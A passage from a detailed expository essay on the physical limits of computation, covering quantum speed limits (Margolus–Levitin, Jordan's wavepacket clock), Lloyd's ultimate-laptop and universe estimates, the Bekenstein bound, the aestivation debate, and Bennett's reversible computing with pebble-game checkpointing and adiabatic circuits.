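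We set the lowest energy level to zero, so no E_n is negative, and write x_n = 2πE_n t/h for the angle hand n has turned.

1. The real part of S(t) is Σ p_n cos x_n, and the imaginary part is −Σ p_n sin x_n.
2. Apply the inequality to each cosine, multiply by p_n and add up: Re S ≥ Σ p_n − (2/π) Σ p_n x_n − (2/π) Σ p_n sin x_n.
3. The weights add up to 1, and the average of the E_n is E, so Σ p_n x_n = 2πEt/h. The last sum is −Im S. This leaves Re S ≥ 1 − 4Et/h + (2/π) Im S.
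4. At the moment τ when the state becomes orthogonal, S = 0, so both its real and imaginary parts are zero. Therefore 0 ≥ 1 − 4Eτ/h, which means τ ≥ h/4E.

The inequality fails for some negative x, so the theorem's energies must be measured from the lowest level. If a machine cannot reach the levels below some minimum, Margolus and Levitin measure from that minimum instead. For a computer that cannot convert its own matter into energy, this excludes nearly all of mc² from the energy that limits its speed.

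At 300 K, a part that holds only kT of energy could flip in 4 × 10^-14 seconds. An H100's clock ticks every 5.5 × 10^-10 seconds, and a flip within one tick needs at least 3 × 10^-25 joules, about 14,000 times less than kT. In a machine like this at room temperature, signals therefore need much more energy to overcome thermal noise than to satisfy the speed limit.

### Flipping back and forth, and moving on

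The fastest possible state with average energy E is an equal superposition of a level at zero energy and a level at 2E. After a time h/(4E), the upper level's phase has advanced by half a turn. The two levels' contributions to the overlap with the initial state then cancel, so the system has flipped to a state fully distinguishable from the first. After another h/(4E), the phase has made a full turn and the system is back where it started. The rate is therefore 4E/h, or about 6 × 10^33 flips per second for an average energy of one joule.

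A computer that only alternated between two states would not be much use. To run through N states that are all orthogonal to one another, a system needs at least N energy levels, and the arrows must cancel at every step. Suppose the sequence repeats exactly after a time T. Every energy must then be a whole multiple of h/T, so that each hand completes whole turns. The cheapest solution gives equal weight to the levels 0, 1, 2, up to N − 1 times h/T. Their average is E = (N − 1)h/2T, so each step takes

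T/N = ((N − 1)/N) × h/2E.

| Orthogonal states in the cycle | Minimum time per step | Maximum steps per second for one joule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | h/4E | 6.0 × 10^33 |
| 3 | h/3E | 4.5 × 10^33 |
| 10 | 0.45 h/E | 3.4 × 10^33 |
| Very many | h/2E | 3.0 × 10^33 |

The maximum rate falls by half as the cycle gets longer, because a long sequence needs weight on high energy levels and a simple flip between two states does not. Margolus and Levitin prove this limit only for sequences that repeat exactly and run at a constant rate. They also show that ordinary large objects, whose energy levels are irregular, can pass through long sequences of very nearly orthogonal states at a rate of 2E/h.

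If E_max is the highest energy in the state, a long cycle can make at most E_max/h steps per second. Setting E_max = mc² gives exactly Bremermann's number, 1.36 × 10^50 per second per kilogram. If mc² is instead the average energy, the maximum is twice as high for long sequences and four times as high for flips. Lloyd uses the limit for flips, 5.4 × 10^50 per second, for a one-kilogram computer.

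Splitting a fixed amount of energy among many processors does not affect the total number of changes they can make per second. A thousand parts with a thousandth of a joule each can together make as many as one part with a joule. But for fast erasure, a parallel machine has a large advantage over a serial one.

### How close a system can come

Levitin and Toffoli (2009), in *The fundamental limit on the rate of quantum dynamics*, showed that the best general bound is the larger of h/4E and h/4ΔE, so no combination of the two is stronger. The two are equal when ΔE = E, as they are for the equal two-level state, and no other kind of state meets either bound exactly. When E and ΔE differ, a system can get arbitrarily close to the larger bound but cannot reach it.

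One of their constructions starts with equal weights at energies 0 and 1, then moves a millionth of the total weight from energy 1 to energy 1,001. While the hand for energy 1 makes one half-turn, the hand for energy 1,001 makes 1,001 half-turns. Since that number is odd, the two hands end up pointing the same way, and their arrows still cancel the arrow for energy 0. The average energy rises by only 0.2% and the spread more than doubles, but the system takes the same time to reach an orthogonal state.

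Systems with a highest energy level obey a further limit, which Ness and colleagues derived in 2022:

τ ≥ h/4(E_top − E),

where E_top is the highest level with any weight. Sönnerborn (2026), in *Systems that saturate the Margolus–Levitin quantum speed limit*, obtains it from the original bound by running time backwards. Reversing the sign of every energy makes the system retrace its path in the same time. The top level is then the lowest one, and the average energy lies E_top − E above it.

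Raising a system's average energy can therefore lower the limit on its speed. A system whose energy levels run from 0 to 10 units needs a time of at least h/4 to reach an orthogonal state when its average energy is 1 unit, at least h/20 at 5 units, and at least h/4 again at 9 units.

Real machines also have noise, which makes their state a statistical mixture of several quantum states. The Margolus–Levitin bound still holds for mixtures, but Sönnerborn shows that a mixture can reach it only if it contains just two energy levels, each of its component states reaches the bound on its own, and the components evolve without overlapping. This rules out any mixture that gives every possible state some probability, so a single qubit (a quantum bit, with two basic states) can't reach the bound if it has any noise. Sönnerborn also extends the limit of Ness and colleagues to mixtures.

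These results also cover partial changes. If the new state can still have an overlap of one half with the old one, the minimum time is a little over a quarter of h/4E. A machine that does not need perfectly distinct states at each step can therefore take faster steps.

All of this assumes that nothing outside the system changes the forces on it. Sönnerborn notes that the Margolus–Levitin bound does not in general extend to systems with changing forces. A chip driven by an external clock is such a system. To apply the bound to the chip, one has to treat the chip and its clock as a single isolated system and count the energy of both.

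### Energy that the machine keeps

In these bounds, E is the energy present in the machine, and the machine need not dissipate any of it. For example, the two-level state that reaches the Margolus–Levitin bound has the same average energy before and after a flip.

Following a result by the physicist Léon Brillouin, Bremermann thought that observing a signal of frequency ν must dissipate at least hν once hν exceeds kT. At 300 K, this happens at about 6 × 10^12 cycles per second. He therefore advised designers to use many slow channels.

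The billiard-ball computer of Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli is a counterexample to the idea that fast computing must use up energy. Bennett and Landauer describe it in *The Fundamental Physical Limits of Computation* (Scientific American, 1985). A ball at a given place and time stands for 1, and an empty place stands for 0. The balls bounce off each other and off fixed mirrors, in a layout that makes their paths carry out logic. If the balls are perfectly elastic and there is no friction, they come out with all the kinetic energy they had at the start, and the mechanism that launched them can absorb and reuse it.

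Making the balls go twice as fast takes four times the kinetic energy, but the operator recovers that energy at the end. The same article explains why nobody builds computers this way. Tiny errors in aim grow with each collision, and the thermal motion of the balls' own molecules would ruin the computation after a few dozen collisions. Correcting the paths would discard information and so release heat.

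A machine can retain its energy as it runs, so the number of steps it can take depends on its running time as well as its energy. Margolus and Levitin describe energy multiplied by time as a count of the distinct states a system can pass through. At a rate of 2E/h states per second, one joule kept in a machine for a year allows about 10^41 states.

### Jordan's counterexample

A change of state is not always a step of a computation. Margolus and Levitin give the example of an atom at rest, which a passing observer sees move through a series of distinct positions although it does nothing useful. They therefore count states only in the frame in which the system as a whole is at rest. *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (Jordan, 2017) describes the opposite problem, a machine that computes a great deal while passing through very few orthogonal states.

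The machine runs a quantum circuit of G gates. Besides the qubits that hold the data, it has a row of clock qubits, exactly one of which is 1. The position of that 1 records how many gates have acted. Fixed forces connect neighbouring positions. When the 1 moves forward from position x − 1 to x, gate x acts on the data, and when the 1 moves back, the machine undoes the gate. The 1 travels along the row like a free particle on a track.

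If the 1 always had a definite position, every move would take the machine to an orthogonal state, because a measurement could tell "position 5" from "position 6" with certainty. A quantum particle can instead be spread out in a wavepacket. Jordan makes the wavepacket about G positions wide, so moving it by one position hardly changes the state. With a million gates, each such move shifts the wavepacket by about a millionth of its width.

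At the start, such a wide packet would already cover positions where some of the gates had acted. Jordan therefore adds G dummy gates that do nothing before the circuit and another G after it. The run then has three stages:

1. The packet covers the first G positions, where no real gate has acted and the data still hold the input.
2. The packet covers the middle G positions, and the machine is in a superposition of all the stages of the computation.
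3. The packet covers the last G positions, where every gate has acted and the data hold the answer.

The three states are orthogonal to one another, and there are essentially only three of them whether G is a thousand or a billion.

A broad packet also needs very little energy, because it varies gently from one position to the next. If the forces between qubits keep the same strength, both the average energy and its spread fall in proportion to 1/G², while the running time grows as G². Making the circuit a thousand times longer has these effects:

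| Quantity | Change when G grows a thousandfold |
|---|---|
| Average energy above the lowest level | A million times smaller |
| Running time | A million times longer |
| Gates per second | A thousand times fewer |
| Energy × time | Unchanged |
| Gates per second per unit of energy | A thousand times more |

The machine satisfies the Margolus–Levitin bound throughout. In a worked example, Jordan uses 2G dummy gates at each end to allow for the gradual spreading of the packet, and the machine finishes all G gates with a probability of at least 88%. Its average energy multiplied by its running time is about 72ħ, however large G is. This allows at most 46 moves to an orthogonal state, yet the machine can complete a million or a billion gates. Jordan gives the bound as h/2E instead of h/4E, but the factor of two does not change the conclusion, because the ratio of gates to energy can grow without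 limit.

The gates act in the right order even though a small energy spread leaves the time of each gate very uncertain, because these uncertainties are correlated. Gate 5 may act early or late, but always after gate 4, since the clock can't reach position 5 without passing position 4.

Every gate that changes a bit in a conventional computer chip takes the circuit to an orthogonal state, so the energy in the circuits still limits how fast bits can change. Jordan's result shows that energy alone does not imply a limit on gates per second that holds for all possible machines.

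### Assumptions that would restore a limit

In Jordan's basic design, the machine gets slower as the circuit grows, and only the ratio of its speed to its energy increases. Jordan does not conclude from this that computers could be infinitely fast. A second version keeps a constant speed by making the packet travel without spreading, as light does in empty space. Its energy spread still shrinks as 1/G, but its average energy does not approach the lowest level, so this version is a counterexample to limits based on energy spread but not to those based on average energy.

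For the basic machine to get faster as the number of gates, G, grows while its energy stays constant, the forces between qubits would have to grow in proportion to G². A thousand times as many gates would require forces a million times stronger. Jordan leaves open whether any design could gain speed without limit while both its energy and its forces stay bounded. If none could, a maximum strength for the forces would be enough to restore a speed limit.

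Noise is another open question. The wavepacket has to stay intact as its energy shrinks, and Jordan knew of no proof that such a machine could tolerate imperfect parts or outside disturbances.

Space is a more definite constraint. The simple clock needs at least one qubit per gate, so the machine grows with the length of its program. The worked example needs about five million clock qubits for a million gates. Jordan shows how to use fewer by letting several clock qubits be 1 at the same time. If three are 1 at once, about 310 clock qubits would be enough, but each force would have to act on up to eight qubits at once, and Jordan found no way to arrange the qubits so that those eight are always close together.

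If qubit density and signal speed both have maximums, a gate on two neighbouring qubits takes at least the distance between them divided by the maximum signal speed. For qubits 2 × 10^-10 metres apart, roughly the spacing of atoms in a solid, and signals at the speed of light, this minimum time is about 7 × 10^-19 seconds. For two typical qubits in a machine with 10^24 of them, the minimum is about 7 × 10^-11 seconds, or about a hundred million times longer.

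Bremermann's colleague W. W. Bledsoe, who discussed the conjecture with him, had used similar reasoning in 1960. He combined Bremermann's limit with the speed of light and a maximum density of 20 grams per cubic centimetre, and found that no computer could fetch a bit from memory in less than about 10^-20 seconds. This limits serial machines, but a larger machine can still do more by working in parallel.

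The density limit could come from basic physics instead of the size of atoms. Jacob Bekenstein proposed that a system of energy E that fits within a radius R can hold at most 2πER/(ħc ln 2) bits. Using this bound would bring energy back into the calculation, along with size. Jordan doubts that such a bound can simply be combined with the speed of light, because the idea of a definite location may break down where quantum effects and gravity are both strong. A limit based on the spacing of atoms avoids that problem, but it depends on the machine's materials and size and can't be found by measuring the machine's energy.

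## Estimates of the most that matter could compute

The speed bound sets a maximum rate of computation for any amount of energy, and a kilogram of matter contains mc² = 9.0 × 10^16 joules. In 2000, Lloyd used these two facts to describe an "ultimate laptop", a one-kilogram, one-litre computer that runs as fast and stores as much as physics allows.

### One kilogram in one litre

Lloyd takes mc² as the machine's average energy above its lowest level, which allows 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. This is four times Bremermann's limit because Bremermann treats mc² as the highest energy instead of the average, and Lloyd counts flips back and forth instead of steps through a long sequence of new states.

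The memory depends on entropy: the most bits the machine can store is its maximum entropy divided by k ln 2. Lloyd estimates this maximum by imagining that the whole kilogram turns into light:

1. Thermal radiation in a volume V has energy E = π²V(kT)⁴/(15ħ³c³). For 9.0 × 10^16 joules in a litre, kT is 8.1 × 10^-15 joules, so T is 5.9 × 10^8 K.
2. The entropy of this radiation is 4E/3T, or 2.0 × 10^8 joules per kelvin.
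3. Dividing by k ln 2 gives 2.1 × 10^31 bits.

The calculation includes only photons, so the true maximum is higher. The increase is slight because the entropy grows only as the fourth root of the number of particle types.

Lloyd uses the temperature to count the machine's possible states. He assumes complete control over the machine, so nothing about its actual state is random, although to an outsider it would still look like a thermonuclear explosion.

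If all the bits share the work equally, each one flips about 2.5 × 10^19 times per second. Light takes 3.3 × 10^-10 seconds to cross ten centimetres, and in that time each bit flips more than eight billion times. Distant parts of the machine would therefore have to work almost independently.

### Getting rid of errors

An error-correcting code can restore a wrong bit, but the record of what went wrong has to leave the machine. Lloyd works out how fast it can leave as thermal radiation:

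1. A one-litre cube has a surface of 0.06 square metres. At 5.9 × 10^8 K, it radiates 4.0 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun.
2. Each bit takes kT ln 2 with it, or 5.6 × 10^-15 joules, so about 7 × 10^40 bits can leave per second.
3. The machine performs 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second, so it can afford about one error in 10^10.

(Lloyd's article gives the surface as 0.01 square metres and a rate per square metre six times too high, but the two slips cancel.)

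At that power, the machine radiates its entire mass-energy in about 0.2 nanoseconds, so it needs new energy at the same rate. Lloyd concludes that a real machine would have to run more slowly.

The error rate probably has to be lower than one in 10^10, because Lloyd allows only one bit per error. The record must also show where the error happened, which takes nearly 40 bits when errors are this rare. With the formula that Reilly and Lloyd use for the entropy of errors, the limit falls to about 3.5 errors in 10^12 operations. The ultimate laptop's speed depends on the energy it holds, but it needs continuous power to maintain that speed unless it makes no errors.

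### Ordinary matter and black holes

Lloyd also estimates how fast a kilogram of ordinary matter could compute. It contains about 10^25 atomic nuclei, each of which could store a bit, and electromagnetic forces could flip each bit about 10^15 times per second. The total is 10^40 operations per second, and the ultimate laptop could perform about 50 billion times as many.

The speed bound allows 10^40 flips per second with as little as 1.7 million joules, less than half the energy that a kilogram of TNT releases. Lloyd's two figures therefore differ by roughly the same factor as chemical energy and mass-energy.

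Heat would still be a problem. If each operation erased a random bit at 300 K, the kilogram would give off at least 3 × 10^19 watts, more than a hundred times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. If it erased only the record of its errors, and made one error in 10^15 operations, the minimum would fall to about 1.4 megawatts.

At the other extreme, a kilogram compressed to a radius of 1.5 × 10^-27 metres becomes a black hole. Its energy is unchanged, so its maximum speed is too, but its memory shrinks to 3.8 × 10^16 bits. A signal can travel around the hole in about the time it takes to flip a bit, so this computer is completely serial. Lloyd expects it to evaporate within about 10^-19 seconds, after at most 10^32 operations.

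Reilly and Lloyd doubt that anyone could program a black-hole computer. It performs far more operations in its lifetime than it has bits to store errors in, so by their formula a one-kilogram black hole could tolerate only about five errors in 10^16 operations. Decoding the answer from the radiation it leaves behind might also take an enormous computation.

### The Bekenstein bound

A black hole stores as much as the Bekenstein bound allows for its energy and size. In units of entropy, the bound is S ≤ 2πkER/ħc for a system of energy E and radius R. Bousso (2018), in *Black hole entropy and the Bekenstein bound*, retraces the argument for it:

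1. A black hole has entropy in proportion to its surface area. If it had none, anyone could destroy entropy by dropping hot gas into it.
2. Suppose someone lowers a box of radius R towards the hole on a string and uses the pull on the string to do work. The lower the box hangs, the less energy it will add to the hole.
3. The centre of the box can get no closer than R before part of the box falls in. Dropping the box from there raises the hole's entropy by 2πkER/ħc.
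4. Total entropy cannot fall, so the box held no more entropy than this.

The strength of gravity and the mass of the black hole cancel, so the result should also hold for boxes that never go near one.

For one kilogram in a one-litre sphere, the bound is 1.6 × 10^42 bits, about 75 billion times what Lloyd's radiation stores. The bound grows with radius, so for a given mass it is lowest for a black hole. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) does not account for this and gives 10^17 bits, roughly the black-hole figure, as the most that a kilogram of any material can store. Lloyd's litre of radiation, also one kilogram, stores about 200 trillion times as much.

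Physicists argued for decades about whether the bound was true and how to define its terms. Quantum effects can give the space inside some cavities negative energy, for which the formula makes no sense. A world with an enormous number of photon types also seemed to violate the bound, because a box could gain unlimited entropy just from uncertainty about which type it held.

Casini (2008), in *Relative entropy and the Bekenstein bound*, removed these problems by measuring entropy relative to that of empty space. The bound then holds automatically for every quantum state. *Introduction to Black Hole Thermodynamics* (2024) explains that extra particle types no longer violate it, because fluctuations of empty space become important when there are many types. But Casini's version replaces ER with a more abstract quantity, which matches ER only when an object has a clear size and position. Casini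 also concluded that the bound probably adds no new constraint to quantum physics.

Longo (2024), in *A Bekenstein-type bound in QFT*, proved a similar inequality that does use ordinary energy. It limits how far a state can differ from empty space, which is not quite the same as how much information the state can store. Longo wrote that a complete derivation of Bekenstein's original formula was still missing. For a litre of radiation, whose size and energy are clear, the bound seems to be a safe but very loose limit on memory.

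*Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity* (Borsten and Kim, 2026) gives a limit of the same form for time. Someone who accelerates away from a computer and returns ages less than the computer does, and so gets the answer sooner by their own clock. Acceleration also makes empty space feel warm, so the traveller's tolerance for heat limits the gain. This limit is extremely high. A traveller who can stand 300 K could in theory gain a factor of e^(10^14) in one second. The limit matters because it rules out schemes for fitting an infinite computation into a finite time.

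### The whole universe

*Computational capacity of the universe* (Lloyd, 2002) applies the same reasoning to everything close enough for its light to have reached us. Lloyd assumes that the universe is about 10^10 years old, that its density is about 10^-27 kilograms per cubic metre, and that matter has held most of its energy for most of that time. He ignores factors smaller than about ten.

The region has a volume of about (ct)³, where t is the age of the universe, so its energy is about ρc⁵t³, where ρ is the density. Dividing by ħ gives the operations per second, and multiplying by t gives the total:

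operations ≈ ρc⁵t⁴/ħ ≈ 10^120.

Converting all the matter to radiation gives a memory of about 10^90 bits. The maximum rises to about 10^120 bits if the area of the region's boundary determines how much it can store, as some theories of gravity suggest. Lloyd cautions that an accurate figure must wait for a full quantum theory of gravity. *Natural Intelligence* (2025) nevertheless quotes 10^120 operations on 10^120 bits as the limit.

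Lloyd considers it uncontroversial that all the matter in the universe could have performed at most 10^120 operations so far. He also takes this as the minimum number of operations a quantum computer would need to simulate the universe. He leaves open whether the universe has performed that many, which depends on whether every change of state counts as an operation.

### Limits and illustrations

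Only some of these figures are limits, and each limit has conditions.

| Figure | Status | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second for 1 kg | Upper limit on flips | Limits logic gates only if each gate needs a flip, which Jordan's machine avoids |
| 2.1 × 10^31 bits in 1 litre | Estimate, slightly low | All the mass becomes light under perfect control |
| 1.6 × 10^42 bits in 1 litre | Upper limit, very loose | Entropy and energy have their ordinary meanings |
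| 4 × 10^26 watts, one error in 10^10 | Illustration | The machine runs at full speed and expels errors only as radiation |
| 10^40 operations per second for 1 kg | Illustration | One bit per nucleus and 10^15 flips per second |
| 10^120 operations for the universe | Upper limit on flips, to within a few factors of ten | All the energy goes into computing |
| 10^120 bits for the universe | Conjecture | An untested theory of gravity |

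The 10^40 figure is the most relevant to hardware someone might build, but it is one of the least rigorous. Lloyd chose the two numbers behind it as plausible values for atoms, and no theorem prevents a better design from exceeding them.

### Counting computation by energy, entropy and work

The speed limits in the table depend on how much energy a machine contains, and they do not show how much it uses up. Reilly and Lloyd propose three ways to measure a computation by its physical resources:

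- **Energy multiplied by time.** This is the count of possible state changes that Margolus and Levitin described, or 4Et/h for flips. Energy that a machine holds counts even if the machine does nothing useful with it.
- **Negentropy.** This is the difference between a system's maximum entropy and its actual entropy, and it equals the number of blank bits that the system can supply. A blank gigabyte has 8 billion bits of negentropy, and a gigabyte of random data has none.
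- **Free energy.** This is the part of the energy that can do work, E − TS. The measure is how much of it the computation uses.

Reilly and Lloyd argue that a machine that makes errors at a steady rate needs fresh blank bits in proportion to the number of steps it performs, and that supplying those bits takes free energy. They therefore suggest free energy as the natural measure of computation as a whole.

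However, the free energy needed per operation depends on the error rate. At 300 K, one joule can in principle correct the errors in about 2 × 10^25 operations if one in a million goes wrong. If only one in 10^15 goes wrong, it can do so for about 7 × 10^33. A limit on free energy therefore limits the number of operations only if the error rate cannot fall below some known value.

Estimates for other systems also depend on what counts as an operation. Reilly and Lloyd count each chemical bond that forms or breaks in a living cell as an operation, which gives 10^20 to 10^22 operations per second for one person. They compare this with 10^21 FLOP per second for all the world's computers. But a FLOP involves many bit operations, so similar totals do not mean similar amounts of computing.

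### Waiting for a colder universe

The minimum heat released by erasing a bit is proportional to temperature, so a given amount of energy can allow more computation as the universe cools. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, suggest that this could explain why we see no aliens. Advanced civilizations may have stored their energy and gone to sleep until the universe is colder.

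The background radiation that fills space is now at about 3 K. In about 1.4 trillion years, it will level off near 2.7 × 10^-30 K, the lowest temperature that the expansion of the universe allows. A joule could then erase about 10^30 times as many bits as it can today. Reversible computers would benefit too, since they still have to erase their errors.

The full factor of 10^30 is out of reach at any useful speed, because a working computer warms itself. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that a civilization 50 million parsecs in radius, the size of a supercluster of galaxies, would stay at 2.8 × 10^-11 K if it used one watt. This is about 10^19 times warmer than the final background. Near 10^-30 K, the same civilization would need about 10^17 years to radiate the heat from one erasure. They consider 10^-8 K more realistic, because quantum effects cause most errors below that temperature and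 further cooling would not help. At 10^-8 K, a joule is enough for about 300 million times as many erasures as at 3 K.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reply that there is no reason to wait for the universe to cool. They argue that the scarce resource is negentropy, not energy, and that one bit of negentropy erases one random bit at any temperature. Sandberg and colleagues had assumed that the entropy from erasures must go into the background radiation, but at present it can go into many other things not yet in equilibrium.

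A heat engine running between a litre of water at 360 K and a litre at 300 K can power a device that erases bits and puts the entropy into the cooler litre. By the time both litres reach 330 K, they have absorbed about 3.6 × 10^24 random bits. The temperature of space does not affect this number, so a civilization loses nothing by erasing the bits now instead of waiting for space to cool.

Waiting does help if the civilization controls all the matter it can reach, so that none of it wastes negentropy in the meantime, and if that matter has already come to a single temperature. The only remaining resource is then the temperature difference between the matter and the cooling background, and using it early reduces the total number of erasures. By the formula of Bennett and colleagues, if the background falls from 3 K to 1 K, a civilization that runs its engine after each of 100 equal drops gets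 less than 1% of the erasures it would get by waiting until the end.

Sandberg and colleagues had acknowledged that an ordered reservoir could be used to erase information, but they thought that making one would take work unless it occurred naturally. Bennett and colleagues reply that such reservoirs are naturally abundant. Their argument is convincing for the present universe but less certain for the distant future. Both sides treat the background as an unlimited heat sink, and Bennett and colleagues warn that this assumption may fail once its photons become too sparse.

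## Theory: computing without erasing

The Landauer bound sets a minimum heat only for steps that lose information, so its limit on computers depends on how many such steps a computation needs. In 1961 Landauer thought that a useful computer could not avoid them. It could save the data it would otherwise discard, but it would eventually have to erase that data to reuse the memory. In 1973 his IBM colleague Charles Bennett found a way to avoid this erasure.

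### A gate that keeps its inputs

An AND gate loses information because three of its four input pairs give the same output. The Toffoli gate passes its inputs on along with the result. It has three input bits, X, Y and Z. X and Y come out unchanged, and Z flips if X and Y are both 1. If Z starts as 0, it ends as X AND Y:

| X | Y | Z before | Z after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
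| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The gate leaves X and Y unchanged, so the four rows end in four different states. If Z starts as 1, the gate produces the other four possible states. No two inputs share an output, and applying the gate twice restores the original bits.

Lloyd shows that the same gate can also perform NOT and copy a bit. With X and Y set to 1, it turns Z into NOT Z. With Y set to 1 and Z to 0, it copies X into Z. AND, NOT and copying are enough to build any logic circuit, so Toffoli gates are enough too.

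Reversible gates can leave behind intermediate results. Checking whether eight bits are all 1, for example, takes seven ANDs, each of which needs a blank bit for its result. One of those bits ends up holding the answer, and the other six hold results that aren't part of the output. Erasing them would release heat. Instead, the machine can copy the answer to another blank bit and apply the seven gates again in reverse order. This returns all seven working bits to 0, ready for reuse, and leaves only the inputs and the answer.

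### Compute, copy, retrace

Bennett (1973), in *Logical Reversibility of Computation*, proved that this works for every program. His proof uses a Turing machine, an idealised computer that follows a fixed list of rules to read and write symbols on a tape. He adds two blank tapes, one for a history and one for the output:

1. **Compute.** The machine runs the program and writes down on the history tape which rule it used at each step. This record makes every step reversible, even where the program overwrites data or two branches merge.
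2. **Copy.** The machine copies the answer onto the output tape. Since that tape is blank, copying loses no information.
3. **Retrace.** The machine runs the first stage backwards, using the history to undo each step and blanking each entry after use. At the end, the history tape is blank again and the working tape holds the original input.

Ordinary erasure would release heat, because it treats the history as random data. But the program and its input completely determine the history, so retracing can clear it without releasing that heat.

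If the original program takes n steps and gives an answer l symbols long, the reversible version takes 4n + 4l + 5 steps. Bennett splits each original step into a write and a move, so the forward pass takes 2n steps and the backward pass takes another 2n. For a program with a million steps and a 100-symbol answer, the reversible version takes 4,000,405 of these smaller steps and uses 1,000,001 squares of history tape.

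The machine generally has to keep the input, because many inputs may lead to the same answer. If the answer determines the input, as when a program encrypts a file with a known key, Bennett's method can remove the input too. The machine computes the input again from the answer, uses this new copy to clear the old one, and then runs the second calculation backwards to remove the new copy. This requires a practical way to compute the input from the answer. For example, a computer can quickly multiply two large primes but can't quickly recover them from their product.

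According to Reilly and Lloyd, a mathematician named Lecerf showed before Bennett that Turing machines could be reversible, but only one other work cited his paper between 1963 and 1992.

### Saving memory with checkpoints

The main drawback of this method is the length of the history tape. A program that takes a trillion steps but uses only a million squares of memory would need a trillion squares of history. In his 1973 paper, Bennett reduced the storage needed by dividing the program into segments. The machine clears each segment's history before starting the next and keeps only a checkpoint, a copy of its memory at the end of the segment. With the best number of segments, a program of n steps that uses s squares needs about 2√(ns) squares of temporary storage, or two billion in this example.

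In 1989 Bennett went further by removing checkpoints along the way. Vitányi describes the method as a game with pebbles on a row of numbered positions. A pebble on position i means that the machine holds the checkpoint at the end of segment i. The player may add or remove pebble i + 1 only while pebble i is in place, because the machine needs checkpoint i to compute or clear checkpoint i + 1. The input acts as a permanent pebble on position 0.

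Each move is one run of a segment. For eight segments, with + for adding a checkpoint and − for removing one, the moves are:

| Goal | Moves | Checkpoints left |
|---|---|---|
| Reach 4 | +1 +2 −1 +3 +4 −3 +1 −2 −1 | 4 |
| Reach 8 from 4 | +5 +6 −5 +7 +8 −7 +5 −6 −5 | 4 and 8 |
| Remove 4 | +1 +2 −1 +3 −4 −3 +1 −2 −1 | 8 |

This takes 27 runs, and the machine holds at most four checkpoints at once. Doubling the number of segments triples the number of runs but adds only one checkpoint.

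Each run consists of a forward and a backward pass, as in the 1973 method, so the eight segments take 54 passes, nearly seven times the original work. The method therefore saves energy only if a reversible step dissipates less than about a seventh as much as an ordinary one.

The machine can reduce the extra work by using more memory. It can complete ten blocks of segments, rather than two, before going back to remove the first nine checkpoints.

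| Blocks in each group | Segments | Runs | Most checkpoints held |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,048,576 | 3.5 billion | 21 |
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 47 million | 55 |

*Relativized Separation of Reversible and Irreversible Space-Time Complexity Classes* (2017) gives the general result. If a program takes time T and memory S, Bennett's method can run it reversibly in time proportional to T^(1+ε) and memory proportional to S log T. ε can be any positive number, but a smaller ε requires more checkpoints. Working in pairs takes time of about T^1.58. Li and Vitányi proved in 1996 that no other pebble-game strategy needs fewer checkpoints than this one. *Reversible Simulation of Irreversible Computation by Pebble Games* describes a compromise in which the machine saves memory by erasing a limited amount of data.

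Klaus-Jörn Lange, Pierre McKenzie and Alain Tapp found a method outside the pebble game that needs no history. All the states from which a program would reach a given final state form a tree, which branches wherever two states lead to the same next state. Their machine walks around this tree in a fixed order, so its current position determines both its next move and its last one. The memory it needs is only proportional to S. But the tree may contain a large share of the machine's possible states, of which there are about 10^30 with 100 bits of memory, so the time can grow exponentially with S.

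Buhrman, Tromp and Vitányi found methods between these extremes, which take less than exponential time and less memory than the square of S. Nobody knows a general method that keeps both time and memory within a constant factor of the original, and *Relativized Separation* conjectures that none exists.

These overheads apply to the automatic conversion of an arbitrary program, but some tasks have almost none. A machine that replaces the numbers a and b with a and a + b loses no information, because subtraction recovers b.

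### Charging a wire slowly

A reversible program saves energy only if the circuits running it waste little. In an ordinary chip, a transistor suddenly connects an uncharged wire of capacitance C to a supply at voltage V. A charge of CV flows onto the wire, and the supply provides CV² of energy. The wire stores ½CV², and the other half becomes heat in the resistance along the way. Lowering the resistance does not reduce this heat, because a larger current then flows for a shorter time. When the chip later connects the wire to ground, the stored energy becomes heat too.

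Suppose the supply voltage instead rises in ten equal steps. Each step wastes ½C(V/10)², so all ten together waste a tenth of ½CV². A smooth rise can reduce the waste further. If it lasts for a time τ much longer than RC, where R is the resistance, the current is a nearly constant CV/τ. A current I produces heat at a rate of I²R, so the total is

(CV/τ)² × R × τ = (RC/τ) CV².

Lowering the voltage again over the same time wastes the same amount and returns the stored energy to the supply.

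One millimetre of on-chip wire has a capacitance of about 2 × 10^-13 farads. A plausible resistance for the wire and its transistor is 1,000 ohms, which gives an RC of 2 × 10^-10 seconds. The heat from charging the wire once at 0.65 volts is as follows.

| Charging time | Heat |
|---|---|
| Abrupt | 4.2 × 10^-14 J |
| 20 nanoseconds | 8.5 × 10^-16 J |
| 6 milliseconds | 2.8 × 10^-21 J |
| 12 milliseconds | 1.4 × 10^-21 J |

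When charging takes 6 milliseconds, the heat is slightly below kT ln 2 at 300 K, and slower charging reduces it further. The heat can fall below kT ln 2 because charging a wire to a known voltage erases no information.

An adiabatic circuit also needs logic that preserves information. To recover a wire's energy, the circuit has to connect it to a supply already at the same voltage, then lower that voltage gradually. The correct starting voltage depends on whether the wire holds a 0 or a 1. If the rest of the machine no longer contains that information, the supply may not match the wire, and a mismatch dissipates ½CV². In today's chips this is far more than kT ln 2, so engineers have a practical reason to use reversible logic long before they get near the Landauer bound.

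### The best speed

The formula for gradual charging suggests that slower is always better, but leakage prevents this. Suppose a circuit performs f operations per second. Each change of voltage can take a time proportional to 1/f, so the heat from resistance is af per operation, where a is a constant. Leakage uses a steady power b whether the circuit is busy or not, which adds b/f per operation. The total is

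e(f) = af + b/f.

To find the minimum, set the derivative a − b/f² to zero. The best frequency and the lowest energy per operation are

f = √(b/a) and e = 2√(ab).

At this frequency, resistance and leakage waste the same amount of energy. Running at twice or half this frequency raises the energy per operation by 25%.

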